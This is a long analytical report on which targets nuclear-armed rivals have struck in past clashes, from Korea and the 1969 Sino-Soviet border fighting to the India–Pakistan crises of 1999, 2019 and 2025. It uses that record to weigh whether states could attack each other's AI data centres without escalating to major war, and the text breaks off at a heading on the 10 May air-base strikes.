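# Border Posts, Air Bases and AI Data Centres: Which Targets Nuclear-Armed States Have Struck, and What That Implies for Attacks on AI Clusters

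## The question and the terms it depends on

Nuclear-armed rivals have seldom fought each other directly. When they have, they have hit border posts, militant camps and military bases, and the fighting has ended short of major war. There is no known case of one openly attacking the other's main economic or strategic-industrial sites, such as large power stations, oil terminals or arms factories. Political scientists call a pair of states a dyad, so a pair of nuclear-armed rivals is a nuclear dyad.

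This pattern has mattered to a dispute about artificial intelligence since 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects rather than let it pull far ahead, and that the sabotage might include bombing data centres. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes urged the US government to consider strikes on Chinese data centres as one way to stop China from reaching human-level AI first.

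A national AI cluster would be a much greater loss to a country than a militant camp, though a handful of missiles could wreck either one. A camp is a few buildings and a training ground. India bombed several such sites in Pakistan in May 2025, and whatever Pakistan's leaders felt about the deaths and the insult, losing the buildings left their country no poorer or weaker. An AI cluster costs billions of dollars, and its backers expect much of the country's future economic and military strength to come from it. India and Pakistan stopped fighting after four days. Would the United States or China stop as soon if the other had just destroyed its largest AI cluster?

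### Deterrence and the room it leaves for small wars

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, define deterrence as shaping how others perceive risk in order to influence what they do. Nuclear deterrence depends on what the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez describes as the capacity to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of one's own. A state with this capacity can deter an attack it could not stop by making the attacker certain of regretting it.

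Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each side can destroy the other no matter who shoots first. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists what it requires. A nuclear attack must be unmistakable, and the victim must be able to see it coming and tell who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons must survive to strike back, and the attacker must be unable to count on intercepting them. The weapons must not launch themselves, and both governments must know all of this about each other. The paper argues that threats against AI projects lack most of these features.

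A threat of that size works badly against small provocations. Few people would believe that a government would risk its own cities over a shelled border post, so a rival can shell the post and expect a small reply. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. A note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) traces the idea to the British military historian Basil Liddell Hart, who wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely to the same extent that it made total war less likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder developed it into a theory in 1965. In its usual wording, which Robert Jervis gave in 1984, the more stable the military balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence.

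Writers usually cite Snyder for the paradox but omit his reservation. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) points out that his original essay added, "but one could argue precisely the opposite." If every clash between nuclear powers carries some chance of growing into a nuclear war, leaders have reason to avoid small clashes too. History fits both ideas tolerably well, since such clashes do happen, as the paradox predicts, but are rare, as one would expect if leaders fear escalation. A chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) lists the rivalries in which analysts see the paradox at work or likely to arise, including those between the United States and China and between India and Pakistan. It also notes international concern that the resulting clashes could turn nuclear.

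These clashes are limited wars, or smaller than wars. In a limited war, both sides hold back force that they have by restricting their aims, their weapons, the area of the fighting or their choice of targets. Each side infers these limits, without a signed agreement, from what the other does and refrains from doing. This works best where there is a threshold, a boundary that both sides can recognise and whose crossing changes what each expects of the other. Examples are an international border and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant, so a government can escalate while believing that it has only replied in kind.

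How far the two sides will go depends partly on what they are fighting over. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, an article in *International Organization*, models a crisis between two states over an asset that both value, but not enough to launch a deliberate nuclear first strike. They may still fight for it with conventional forces, accepting some risk of a nuclear war that neither would choose. The model therefore covers stakes that are important but not existential. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist best known for arguing that nuclear weapons keep the peace, made a similar distinction. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon* in The National Interest, Waltz held that a limited war between two nuclear states would be very unlikely to escalate, and that threatening an adversary's core interests would be "too risky to contemplate". If someone did threaten them, he expected a very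 limited use of nuclear weapons and no massive exchange.

### Four classes of target

If core interests are the dividing line, then it matters a great deal what an attack hits. Four classes of target cover nearly everything that nuclear-armed states have struck or have conspicuously spared:

- Border positions and militant camps. These are peripheral targets: losing one barely changes a state's power or wealth.
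- Conventional military bases, including airfields, radars, depots and barracks. Their loss weakens a state in the current fight, and the state can often repair or replace them.
- Nuclear forces and their command, meaning the missiles, submarines and bombers themselves, the radars that warn of an attack, and the bunkers and communication links through which leaders would order a launch. Even a conventional strike on these threatens the ability to retaliate on which deterrence depends.
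- Economic and strategic-industrial sites, such as refineries, power stations, ports, chip factories and arms plants. Where such a site stands on a state's own territory, and its economy, industry or long-term military power depends on it, it is a strategic homeland asset.

In practice, the boundaries between these categories are unclear. An ordinary warehouse is an economic site, but no government would call it a strategic asset. An air base may hold both conventional fighters and aircraft with a nuclear role, and a single communications network may carry orders for both. Analysts call this sharing of sites, networks or functions between nuclear and other uses entanglement. It means that an attacker can aim at a conventional base and hit what the victim sees as part of its nuclear force.

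A target's value is separate from its location, so distance from the border is an incomplete measure of escalation, though it does carry political weight. In the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), Christopher Clary reads India's decision to target two cities in the Punjabi heartland as a deliberate political signal that the old geographic safe havens were gone. But the sites themselves, which had links to militant groups, were worth little to Pakistan's economy or army.

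The location of a target does not by itself show how serious an attack on it is. A strike on a police post at the edge of a capital city shows that the attacker is able and willing to reach the capital, but the owner can rebuild the post in weeks. A strike on a missile silo is more serious, even if the silo is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest town, because its owner counts on it for survival.

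The same distinction applies to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with their missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. This would save lives and might soften the part of a government's response that comes from public anger over the deaths, but it would not make the machines less valuable.

### AI clusters and the threat to sabotage them

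An AI cluster is a large group of AI chips, in one data centre or several linked ones, that a developer uses to train or run advanced models. During training, the chips adjust the enormous set of numbers that make up a model and must constantly exchange results, so developers pack them close together and join them with very fast connections. Running a finished model is easier to spread over many sites. Training and running models both need a great deal of electricity and cooling, so the power supply and cooling plant are as much a part of the target as the chips.

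Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres in general as critical infrastructure that is costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the biggest new sites, which they call megacampuses, to become high-value strategic targets. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though none of these three countries has nuclear weapons.

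By the definitions above, a leading national cluster looks like a strategic homeland asset. Estimates of its value depend partly on forecasts about AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that access to AI chips may come to define a nation's power, because many capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce and the number of chips limits how many agents a country can run. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms, better chips and progress in training across scattered sites to eventually make giant data centres unnecessary. If they are right, losing a single cluster would matter less over time.

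In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues named the threat to attack such clusters Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, on the model of MAD. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, on its own would threaten its rivals' survival whether or not it kept control of the system. With control, it may gain weapons and an economy that put its rivals at its mercy, and losing control would endanger them anyway. The rivals will therefore disable the project before it is finished, the argument goes, and once every government understands this, none will make an open bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as a description of where the great powers already stand and as a regime that the powers should work to keep stable.

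Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage against AI developers' offices, devices and messages. The next is covert sabotage, such as stealing a model, quietly spoiling its training, or making chips fail more often. Above a threshold of overt sabotage, the attacker deletes code or launches visible cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them. Above what they call the kinetic threshold, the attacker strikes those same sites physically, with missiles, bombs or drones. The top rung is broader hostilities, with attacks on many data centres at once or threats against assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary because methods lower on the ladder should be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this depends on cyber defences staying weak, because missiles would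 be the only threat left against a project that hackers and saboteurs could no longer reach.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja stress that under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project when it sees an imminent threat, before anyone strikes it. They call this preemption and regard it as self-defence, arguing that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war. The more usual term is a preventive strike, because the attacker wants to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage and there is no attack to answer or forestall. The victim would presumably regard it as a peacetime missile attack on a civilian building.

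Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, for a case where the United States leads China in AI: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence, China therefore attacks American AI projects, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Past fighting between nuclear powers offers little evidence about superintelligence, but it does offer some about whether one such power would dare to strike another and how the other would respond.

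### The demonstrated zone and the inference from it

The demonstrated zone covers the kinds of attack that one nuclear-armed state has made on another without major war following. It is small and based on very few cases. The Stimson Center paper counts the 2025 conflict as only the third example of serious, deadly hostilities directly between two nuclear states, after the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. It also counts the conflict as only the second time that one nuclear state used airpower on another's territory. The tally leaves out the 2020 fighting on the border between India and China, which killed more than twenty soldiers without a shot fired. Morris had two cases to work from when writing a monograph for the US Army Command and General Staff College on what a future war between nuclear powers might look like.

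An attack inside the zone could still go worse than earlier ones did. Going outside it would not necessarily start a major war, but there is no precedent to judge by. That may be because leaders considered striking a nuclear rival's industry and judged it too dangerous, or because they never had enough to gain from it. If the danger deterred them, the same fear might protect AI clusters. If they lacked a motive, a government that believed its survival was at stake in an AI race would have one.

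This report tests the argument that, because the fighting stayed limited when nuclear-armed states bombed each other's territory, a limited strike on an AI facility might also pass without major war. Such a strike could involve a few conventional missiles, one site and few deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues do not argue from past clashes, but their escalation ladder depends on a similar conclusion, because it places the bombing of data centres a rung below broader hostilities, as a step at which the two sides could stop.

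An attack can be "limited" in its means (the number and type of weapons and the number of people they kill) or in how much the victim loses. The attacks in the demonstrated zone were limited in both respects, but a strike on a national AI cluster would be limited only in its means. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended, and that kinetic strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms.

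Such a strike is still conceivable. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let the other gain a decisive advantage. A government might attack a cluster because it fears how valuable the cluster's output could be, and the owner would consider that same value when deciding how to respond.

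## What was hit and what was spared in clashes from 1950 to 2019

### Soviet and American pilots over Korea

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. From November 1950, Soviet pilots flew MiG-15 jets with Chinese or North Korean markings from airfields in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, to intercept American aircraft over northern Korea. Moscow forbade them to fly over the sea or close to the front, where the Americans might capture a pilot who had bailed out. The Soviets lost 335 aircraft and about 120 pilots, according to Russian figures. American commanders soon knew they were fighting Soviet pilots, but Washington kept this secret because it feared the public would demand retaliation against the Soviet Union.

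Each side also mostly left the other's air bases alone. American fighters sometimes chased MiGs across the Yalu River into China, but Washington would not let its bombers attack the Manchurian airfields. Soviet pilots stayed away from the American bases in South Korea and Japan. The Americans did bomb North Korean hydroelectric plants along the Yalu in June 1952, which cut power to Manchurian factories, but neither North Korea nor China had nuclear weapons at the time.

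American aircraft attacked Soviet territory once, by mistake. On 8 October 1950, two F-80 jets looking for a North Korean airfield descended through cloud in the wrong place and strafed a Soviet airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, near Vladivostok, which Moscow said was about 100 kilometres from the Korean border. The pilots damaged several parked fighters and killed nobody. Moscow sent a protest note the next day and did not retaliate with force. On 19 October, the United States told the United Nations that its pilots had made a navigational error, expressed regret and offered to pay for the damage. The air force also relieved the commander of the pilots' group.

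At Sukhaya Rechka, one nuclear power attacked an air base deep inside another's territory, and there was no military reply. But the case is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because the American explanation that it was a mistake was true, the damage was slight, and Washington lost very little by apologizing.

### The Ussuri, 1969

Nuclear powers next fought over Zhenbao (Damansky in Russian), an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River about 100 metres from the Chinese bank and 400 from the Soviet one. China and the Soviet Union had been allies in the 1950s but had become bitter rivals for the leadership of world Communism. The CIA's *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1970) treated the border dispute as part of this rivalry. Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), a study for the American research organisation CNA, describes how Moscow increased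 its forces along the border from 14 divisions in 1965 to between 27 and 34 in 1969. Moscow also brought up nuclear missiles with a range of 500 miles.

On the night of 1 March 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto the island and dug in. The next morning, a smaller group marched across the ice in full view, shouting Maoist slogans, and a Soviet border patrol came out to order them off, as it usually did. The Chinese opened fire. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents, puts the Soviet dead at about 50, while Russian accounts usually give 31.

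The Chinese papers translated in the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* offer only clues to why Mao Zedong approved the ambush, so his motive must still be partly inferred. Gerson argues that Mao wanted to deter the Soviet Union by showing that China would fight. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the previous August and claimed a right to intervene in other socialist states, and Mao feared that China might be next. His generals told the troops to fight quickly and then withdraw.

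Moscow saw China as an unpredictable neighbour that had attacked a far stronger power, and concluded that it had to hit back harder. On 15 March, the two sides fought over the island for nine hours. China sent about 2,000 men. The Soviet Union sent at least 50 tanks and armoured carriers, fired some 10,000 artillery rounds, flew 36 sorties and used its new Grad rocket launcher in battle for the first time. Nobody outside the two governments knows how many people died. Gerson notes that the historian Thomas Robinson estimated 60 Soviet and 800 Chinese casualties in one publication and 140 Soviet and 39 Chinese in another.

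Smaller clashes followed along the border. In the worst of them, on 13 August, Soviet troops with armour and two helicopters ambushed and killed 38 Chinese soldiers at Tielieketi in Xinjiang, near Soviet Kazakhstan.

All of this fighting took place at or very near the border, where there were also valuable targets. The Soviet city of Blagoveshchensk stands directly across the Amur River from China, and Soviet leaders worried that a mass Chinese advance could threaten it, along with Khabarovsk, Vladivostok and key points on the Trans-Siberian Railway. China did not move against any of them. After the second battle, Mao reportedly told the army to stop fighting. The Soviet Union did not strike Chinese industry, although it had the bombers and missiles to do so.

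### The soundings about China's nuclear sites

Moscow did talk about attacking one kind of strategic site, China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and by 1969 the CIA estimated that it had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers. In early April, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin's son-in-law and another Soviet official said on a visit to Boston that the Soviet Union would eventually have to destroy this arsenal, even if that took nuclear weapons. In June, Soviet bombers moved from the west of the country to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear facilities. Over the summer, Moscow asked the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy how they would react to a nuclear attack on China.

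The boldest approach came on 18 August, over lunch in Washington. Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy secretary whom Burr identifies as a KGB officer, asked William Stearman of the State Department what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman, taken by surprise, said he could not predict exactly, but Washington would be very concerned and would want to keep out of it. In the early 1960s, before China's first nuclear test, American officials had themselves sounded out Moscow about joint action against the Chinese programme, without success.

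Such an attack would have been a preventive strike. Six days before the lunch, American intelligence agencies wrote that the growing Chinese nuclear threat gave Soviet leaders a reason to attack soon rather than several years later. Their *National Intelligence Estimate* (1969) has since been published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The agencies saw "some chance" that Moscow might think it could hit China's nuclear and missile facilities without getting into a long, large-scale war, but they did not call a strike likely. Of the cases in this period, this one comes closest to what Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do to AI projects.

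American officials disagreed about how seriously to take Davydov's question. State Department analysts gave three reasons why Moscow would hold back:

- It could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon.
- China could rebuild whatever it lost.
- The attack might start a protracted and possibly all-out war.

Secretary of State William Rogers told President Nixon that the chance of a strike was "substantially less than fifty-fifty" and that Davydov was probably just curious. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a staff memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Allen Whiting, a China scholar who had just briefed Kissinger, thought an attack was increasingly likely. In late August, American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can be a sign that a country is preparing to attack.

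William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would be no disaster for the United States and might even solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. But a group of academic consultants warned that even a non-nuclear Soviet strike would badly destabilise Asia and Europe and strengthen Mao at home. The administration settled on public neutrality, while Kissinger looked for ways to lean towards China. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had threatened Moscow with nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson finds nothing in the archives to support this. The closest thing is one committee's recommendation to raise the alert level of American forces if the Soviet Union attacked China with nuclear weapons.

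### How Beijing reacted

Chinese leaders had dismissed the first Soviet nuclear threats. In March, Soviet radio had told Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet nuclear rockets had practically unlimited range and that China had nothing to match them. In a memo of 3 April, a month after the battles on the island, Premier Zhou Enlai called Soviet behaviour an empty show of strength. In July, four senior marshals reported that a major Soviet attack was unlikely.

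This confidence collapsed in August. The Tielieketi ambush surprised Mao because China had not attacked recently. Then, on 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign Communist governments about a strike on China's nuclear programme. Gerson considers this news the more important shock. Moscow had moved from boasting about its rockets in general to discussing a specific attack with other governments, and the Americans believed it enough to say so in public. Within two days, Beijing had ordered a general mobilisation in the border provinces. It told city dwellers to dig air-raid shelters, and it set up a group under Zhou to plan evacuations and move critical industries out of the big cities.

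China had little faith in its own nuclear weapons as a deterrent, so it threatened unlimited war instead. When Kosygin flew to Beijing on 11 September, Zhou told him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end. In an official statement on 7 October, China made the same threat about any raid on its "strategic sites", promising that 700 million people would rise up against it. Beijing had never made this threat over the islands. During the border fighting, it had told its own commanders that the war was local and should stay that way.

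Soviet threats meanwhile became more specific. On 16 September, a London newspaper ran an article by Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, which said that Soviet rockets were aimed at China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of an attack only afterwards. Mao and his defence minister, Lin Biao, convinced themselves that the coming border talks were cover for a surprise attack. In mid-October, the leadership left Beijing, and on 18 October Lin ordered the missile forces to prepare for launch, without asking Mao first. This is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on full alert. Lin's order included a type of missile that was not yet in service. No attack came, and the talks opened on 20 October.

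Beijing responded with propaganda and delay to the battles on the island, which killed at least dozens of people. When its nuclear sites were threatened, its leaders left the capital and it put missiles on alert, even though the threat killed nobody. The clash at Tielieketi and the fears of two suspicious men account for some of that reaction, but it fits the idea that a government judges an attack mainly by what it stands to lose.

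### Whether Moscow meant it

Gerson argues that the threats were meant to frighten China into negotiating, and finds no available evidence that Moscow seriously contemplated a nuclear strike. The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon much the same that September. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, however, Moscow was seriously considering a nuclear strike. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to intimidate China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both.

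The disagreement persists because a state would move bombers, rehearse the attack and ask other governments how they would react whether it was preparing a strike or only trying to make a threat believable. Papers from the Soviet leadership could settle the matter, but historians have not had access to the crucial ones.

They have had to rely on witnesses such as Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States. His memoir describes the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, calling for the use of huge nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat once and for all. Another senior officer, Nikolai Ogarkov, objected that a massive attack would mean world war and that a few bombs would not destroy a country of China's size. Shevchenko's accounts are inconsistent, however. Burr notes that he seems much less hawkish in the memoir than in an American cable from September 1969,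 which reports him telling a US diplomat that China was wrong to think Moscow would not use large nuclear weapons.

Some of the dispute is also about which kind of strike people mean. Gerson allows that Moscow may have thought more seriously about bombing the sites with conventional weapons, and the CIA judged this the most attractive of the Soviet military options. It still risked a long ground war with China and nuclear retaliation with any weapons the bombers missed. Logan and Torigian, in *The 1969 Nuclear Crisis*, put more weight on confusion and contingency, including the leaders' psychology and the politics at the top of both regimes. If they are right, there may have been no single Soviet intention.

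Whichever view is correct, the Soviet Union did not attack the strategic sites of a rival whose nuclear force it could probably have mostly destroyed. That looks like strong evidence of restraint, since the United States and China would both have far more to fear from retaliation today than the Soviet Union did then. But the Soviet threats also worked, because China agreed to negotiate and dropped its demand that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. Nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done if China had kept refusing to negotiate.

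### Attacks on nuclear programmes, and a treaty against them

Governments have bombed nuclear facilities elsewhere. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied when states attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Their statistical tests on cases from 1941 to 2000 found that an attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the country with the programme had a highly autocratic government, or if the two countries' foreign-policy interests diverged widely. They included plans as well as raids; counting only raids would have given them a very small sample and left out every government that came close to attacking and then stopped.

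Their question was about countries without the bomb, so their statistics provide little direct evidence about countries that have it. In the best-known raids of the period, none of the victims could reply with a nuclear weapon. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, and Israel bombed it in 1981. Iraq repeatedly bombed the reactors that Iran was building at Bushehr, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. No nuclear-armed state has openly carried out such a raid on another.

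Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Destroying a reactor or enrichment plant before a country has a bomb can delay its first one by years. Once the country has bombs, the same raid leaves its hidden weapons intact, so the attacker takes a much greater risk for a smaller gain. State Department analysts made both points about China in 1969.

In the 1980s, after Israel destroyed Osirak, Indian officials considered a similar attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Pakistan signalled that it would hit Indian nuclear sites in return. In December 1985, India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, agreed orally not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, who led Pakistan after Zia, put the agreement in writing on 31 December 1988, and it took effect in January 1991.

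The agreement bars each country from any direct or indirect action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations, and from encouraging anyone else to take such action. It covers power and research reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and stores with significant amounts of radioactive material. Every 1 January since 1992, the two governments have exchanged lists of these sites with their coordinates, including after the wars and crises described below. The agreement does not provide for inspections, and neither side has to prove that its list is complete.

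The agreement protects some civilian power stations, so it covers a few sites that fully qualify as strategic homeland assets. It does not mention refineries, dams, ports or ordinary power stations, or missile and air bases as such. India and Pakistan have also mostly not attacked each other's industry, although no treaty requires this.

### Kargil, 1999

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. By the following spring, Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in disputed Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts that Indian troops had left for the winter. Pakistan's government falsely claimed that the soldiers were Kashmiri militants. The posts were up to about ten kilometres inside Indian-held territory. From them, Pakistani gunners could direct fire onto the highway between Srinagar and Leh, India's main supply road to its troops further north.

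India's cabinet sent in the air force on 26 May, with an order not to cross the Line of Control. The order limited the directions from which aircraft could attack small positions on high ridges, and it barred them from striking the camps and supply depots across the line that supported those positions. India lost two jets and a helicopter in the first three days of the air campaign but kept the order in place. It then retook the heights mainly with infantry and artillery. Pakistan's air force stayed out of the fighting almost entirely.

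India counts 527 dead. Pakistan's army later listed about 450 of its own, and Indian estimates of Pakistan's losses are higher. The fighting subsided in July, after Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed, under pressure from President Clinton, to pull his forces back. Bruce Riedel, an aide at that meeting, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use. Pakistani officials have denied this.

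About a thousand soldiers died in the 1999 Kargil war, but the fighting did not spread beyond one stretch of mountains. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to how far a conflict between nuclear powers will escalate. India fought hard for the posts but could retake them without crossing the Line of Control, and Pakistan could give them up without being any poorer or less secure than before it took them. The 2020 brawl between Indian and Chinese soldiers at Galwan stayed within even tighter limits.

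### Balakot, 2019

India did cross the Line of Control twenty years later. On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and the Pakistan-based militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack. On 26 February, Indian jets bombed what India called a Jaish-e-Mohammed training camp near Balakot. The site is tens of kilometres beyond the line, in Pakistan proper, outside the disputed territory. No nuclear-armed state had deliberately bombed a site that far inside another nuclear-armed state before.

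India's government played down the target's importance, calling the raid a "non-military" preemptive action, meaning that it had aimed at militants and avoided Pakistan's armed forces and civilians. It also said many militants had died. Pakistan said the bombs had fallen in a forest and killed nobody, and commercial satellite pictures showed the main buildings still standing.

Pakistan responded the next day with an air raid, dropping bombs near Indian army positions across the Line of Control. Pakistan said it had deliberately aimed at open ground to show what it could have hit, but India said Pakistan had meant to hit military sites and missed. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also shot down one of India's own helicopters by mistake, killing six airmen and a civilian on the ground.

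That night was more dangerous than the bombing had been. Reuters later reported that India had threatened to fire several missiles at Pakistan, and that Pakistan had said it would respond with more. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wrote in his memoirs that his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. No public evidence confirms this. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and the crisis faded.

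Both governments could stop there because neither had lost much and each could tell its public that it had hit back. It also helped that the damage was disputed, since India could claim it had destroyed a camp while Pakistan claimed the bombs had hit an empty hillside. Governments would find it harder to disagree about whether a large power station was still working. Luck also played a part. If the captured pilot had died, or if Pakistan's bombs had landed on an Indian headquarters, India's leaders would have found it much harder to stop.

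The table below sorts the cases by the class of target.

| Target class | Case | Distance from the border | Dead | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border positions and militant camps | Ussuri and Xinjiang, 1969 | At or near the border | Dozens at least; totals disputed | Larger local battles, then Soviet nuclear threats and talks |
| | Kargil, 1999 | Up to about 10 km inside the Indian side | About 1,000 | Indian ground and air attacks on its own side of the line |
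| | Balakot, 2019 (India's raid) | Some tens of km | Disputed; possibly none | Pakistani air raid the next day |
| Conventional military forces and bases | Korean air war, 1950–53 | Over a third country | About 120 Soviet pilots; American losses also | Continued air combat, which both governments kept quiet |
| | Sukhaya Rechka, 1950 (by mistake) | About 100 km | None | Soviet protest, American apology |
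| | Pakistan's raid, 2019 | Just across the Line of Control | None from the bombs | Air battle, missile threats, return of the pilot |
| Nuclear forces and their command | No attack; Soviet threats in 1969 | – | – | Chinese mobilisation and nuclear alert |
| Economic and strategic-industrial sites | No attack | – | – | – |

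## May 2025: from militant camps to air bases

Six years after Balakot, India and Pakistan fought again, and within four days each had attacked types of targets that both had spared in 2019. The crisis began on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them Hindu tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, a little-known group, claimed the attack and then withdrew the claim. India blamed militants based in Pakistan, which denied any involvement and said it would join a neutral investigation.

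India began with non-military measures. On 23 April it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, the 1960 agreement that divides the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries. Pakistan replied the next day, two weeks before the first missile was fired, that it would regard any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war.

### The nine sites of 7 May

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites it described as terrorist infrastructure. In its announcement, *Operation Sindoor* (2025), India's Ministry of Defence called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said they had targeted no Pakistani military facilities.

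By India's count, five of the sites were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in the Pakistani province of Punjab. Pakistan acknowledged only six, two in Kashmir and four in Punjab, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). Seven of India's nine were close to Indian-administered Kashmir, and the Indian army seems to have hit those with guided artillery shells and drones. The other two were deeper in Punjab, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, where the militant groups Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed had their headquarters. India attacked both sites with cruise missiles and glide bombs.

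India said it had killed more than 100 terrorists. Pakistan said the dead were civilians and gave figures ranging from 31 to 40. In the Stimson Center paper, Clary doubts India's number because Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had reportedly been evacuating places that India might bomb.

India probably lost some aircraft because it spared the Pakistani military. Air forces normally begin by attacking the enemy's radars and anti-aircraft missiles, but that would have meant killing soldiers on the first night, so India left these defences alone. Pakistan shot down several Indian jets within hours, and claims the total was six. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified the wreckage at two of them as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, types that Pakistan does not fly. Indian pilots had suffered similar losses at Kargil because they were ordered not to cross the Line of Control.

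Clary thinks the fighting could have ended that day. India had bombed the camps, Pakistan had brought down expensive aircraft, and each could have told its public that it had won. Pakistan's leaders apparently decided that this was not enough to deter another Indian attack.

### Drones and radars, 8 and 9 May

India says that Pakistan sent drones and missiles against military targets in 15 places the following night. *Pakistan’s Bid to Escalate Negated*, a statement from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, lists places from Srinagar in Kashmir to Bhuj in Gujarat, near the Arabian Sea. Pakistan's military spokesmen repeatedly denied any attack until the last night of the conflict. Videos and debris show that Indian air defences were firing at something. Indian newspapers later described most of the drones as cheap and basic, and suggested that Pakistan had used them to clutter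 Indian radar screens and locate air defences.

On the morning of 8 May, India attacked air-defence radars and missile systems in several parts of Pakistan. It reportedly used Israeli-designed Harpy and Harop loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area looking for a target and then dive into it. India said it had "neutralised" a radar at Lahore. Pakistan admitted that one attack had wounded four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment, which gives the Indian claim some support. Pakistan sent more drones the next night, and India again responded with attacks, aimed at four air-defence sites. India says it destroyed another radar, but there is less evidence for this second round.

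India described its reply as being in the same domain and of the same intensity as Pakistan's attack. Many Pakistanis had no reason to see it that way, because their government had told them Pakistan had not attacked, so the Indian drones looked like fresh aggression. Even someone who believed the Indian account might have objected that India had targeted Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, while Pakistan had targeted fairly small cities in northern and western India.

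Each radar that India destroyed also made it easier to send missiles further into Pakistan the following night. What India presented as a proportionate reply could therefore look to Pakistan like preparation for a bigger attack, and India launched one two days later.

### The air bases, 10 May

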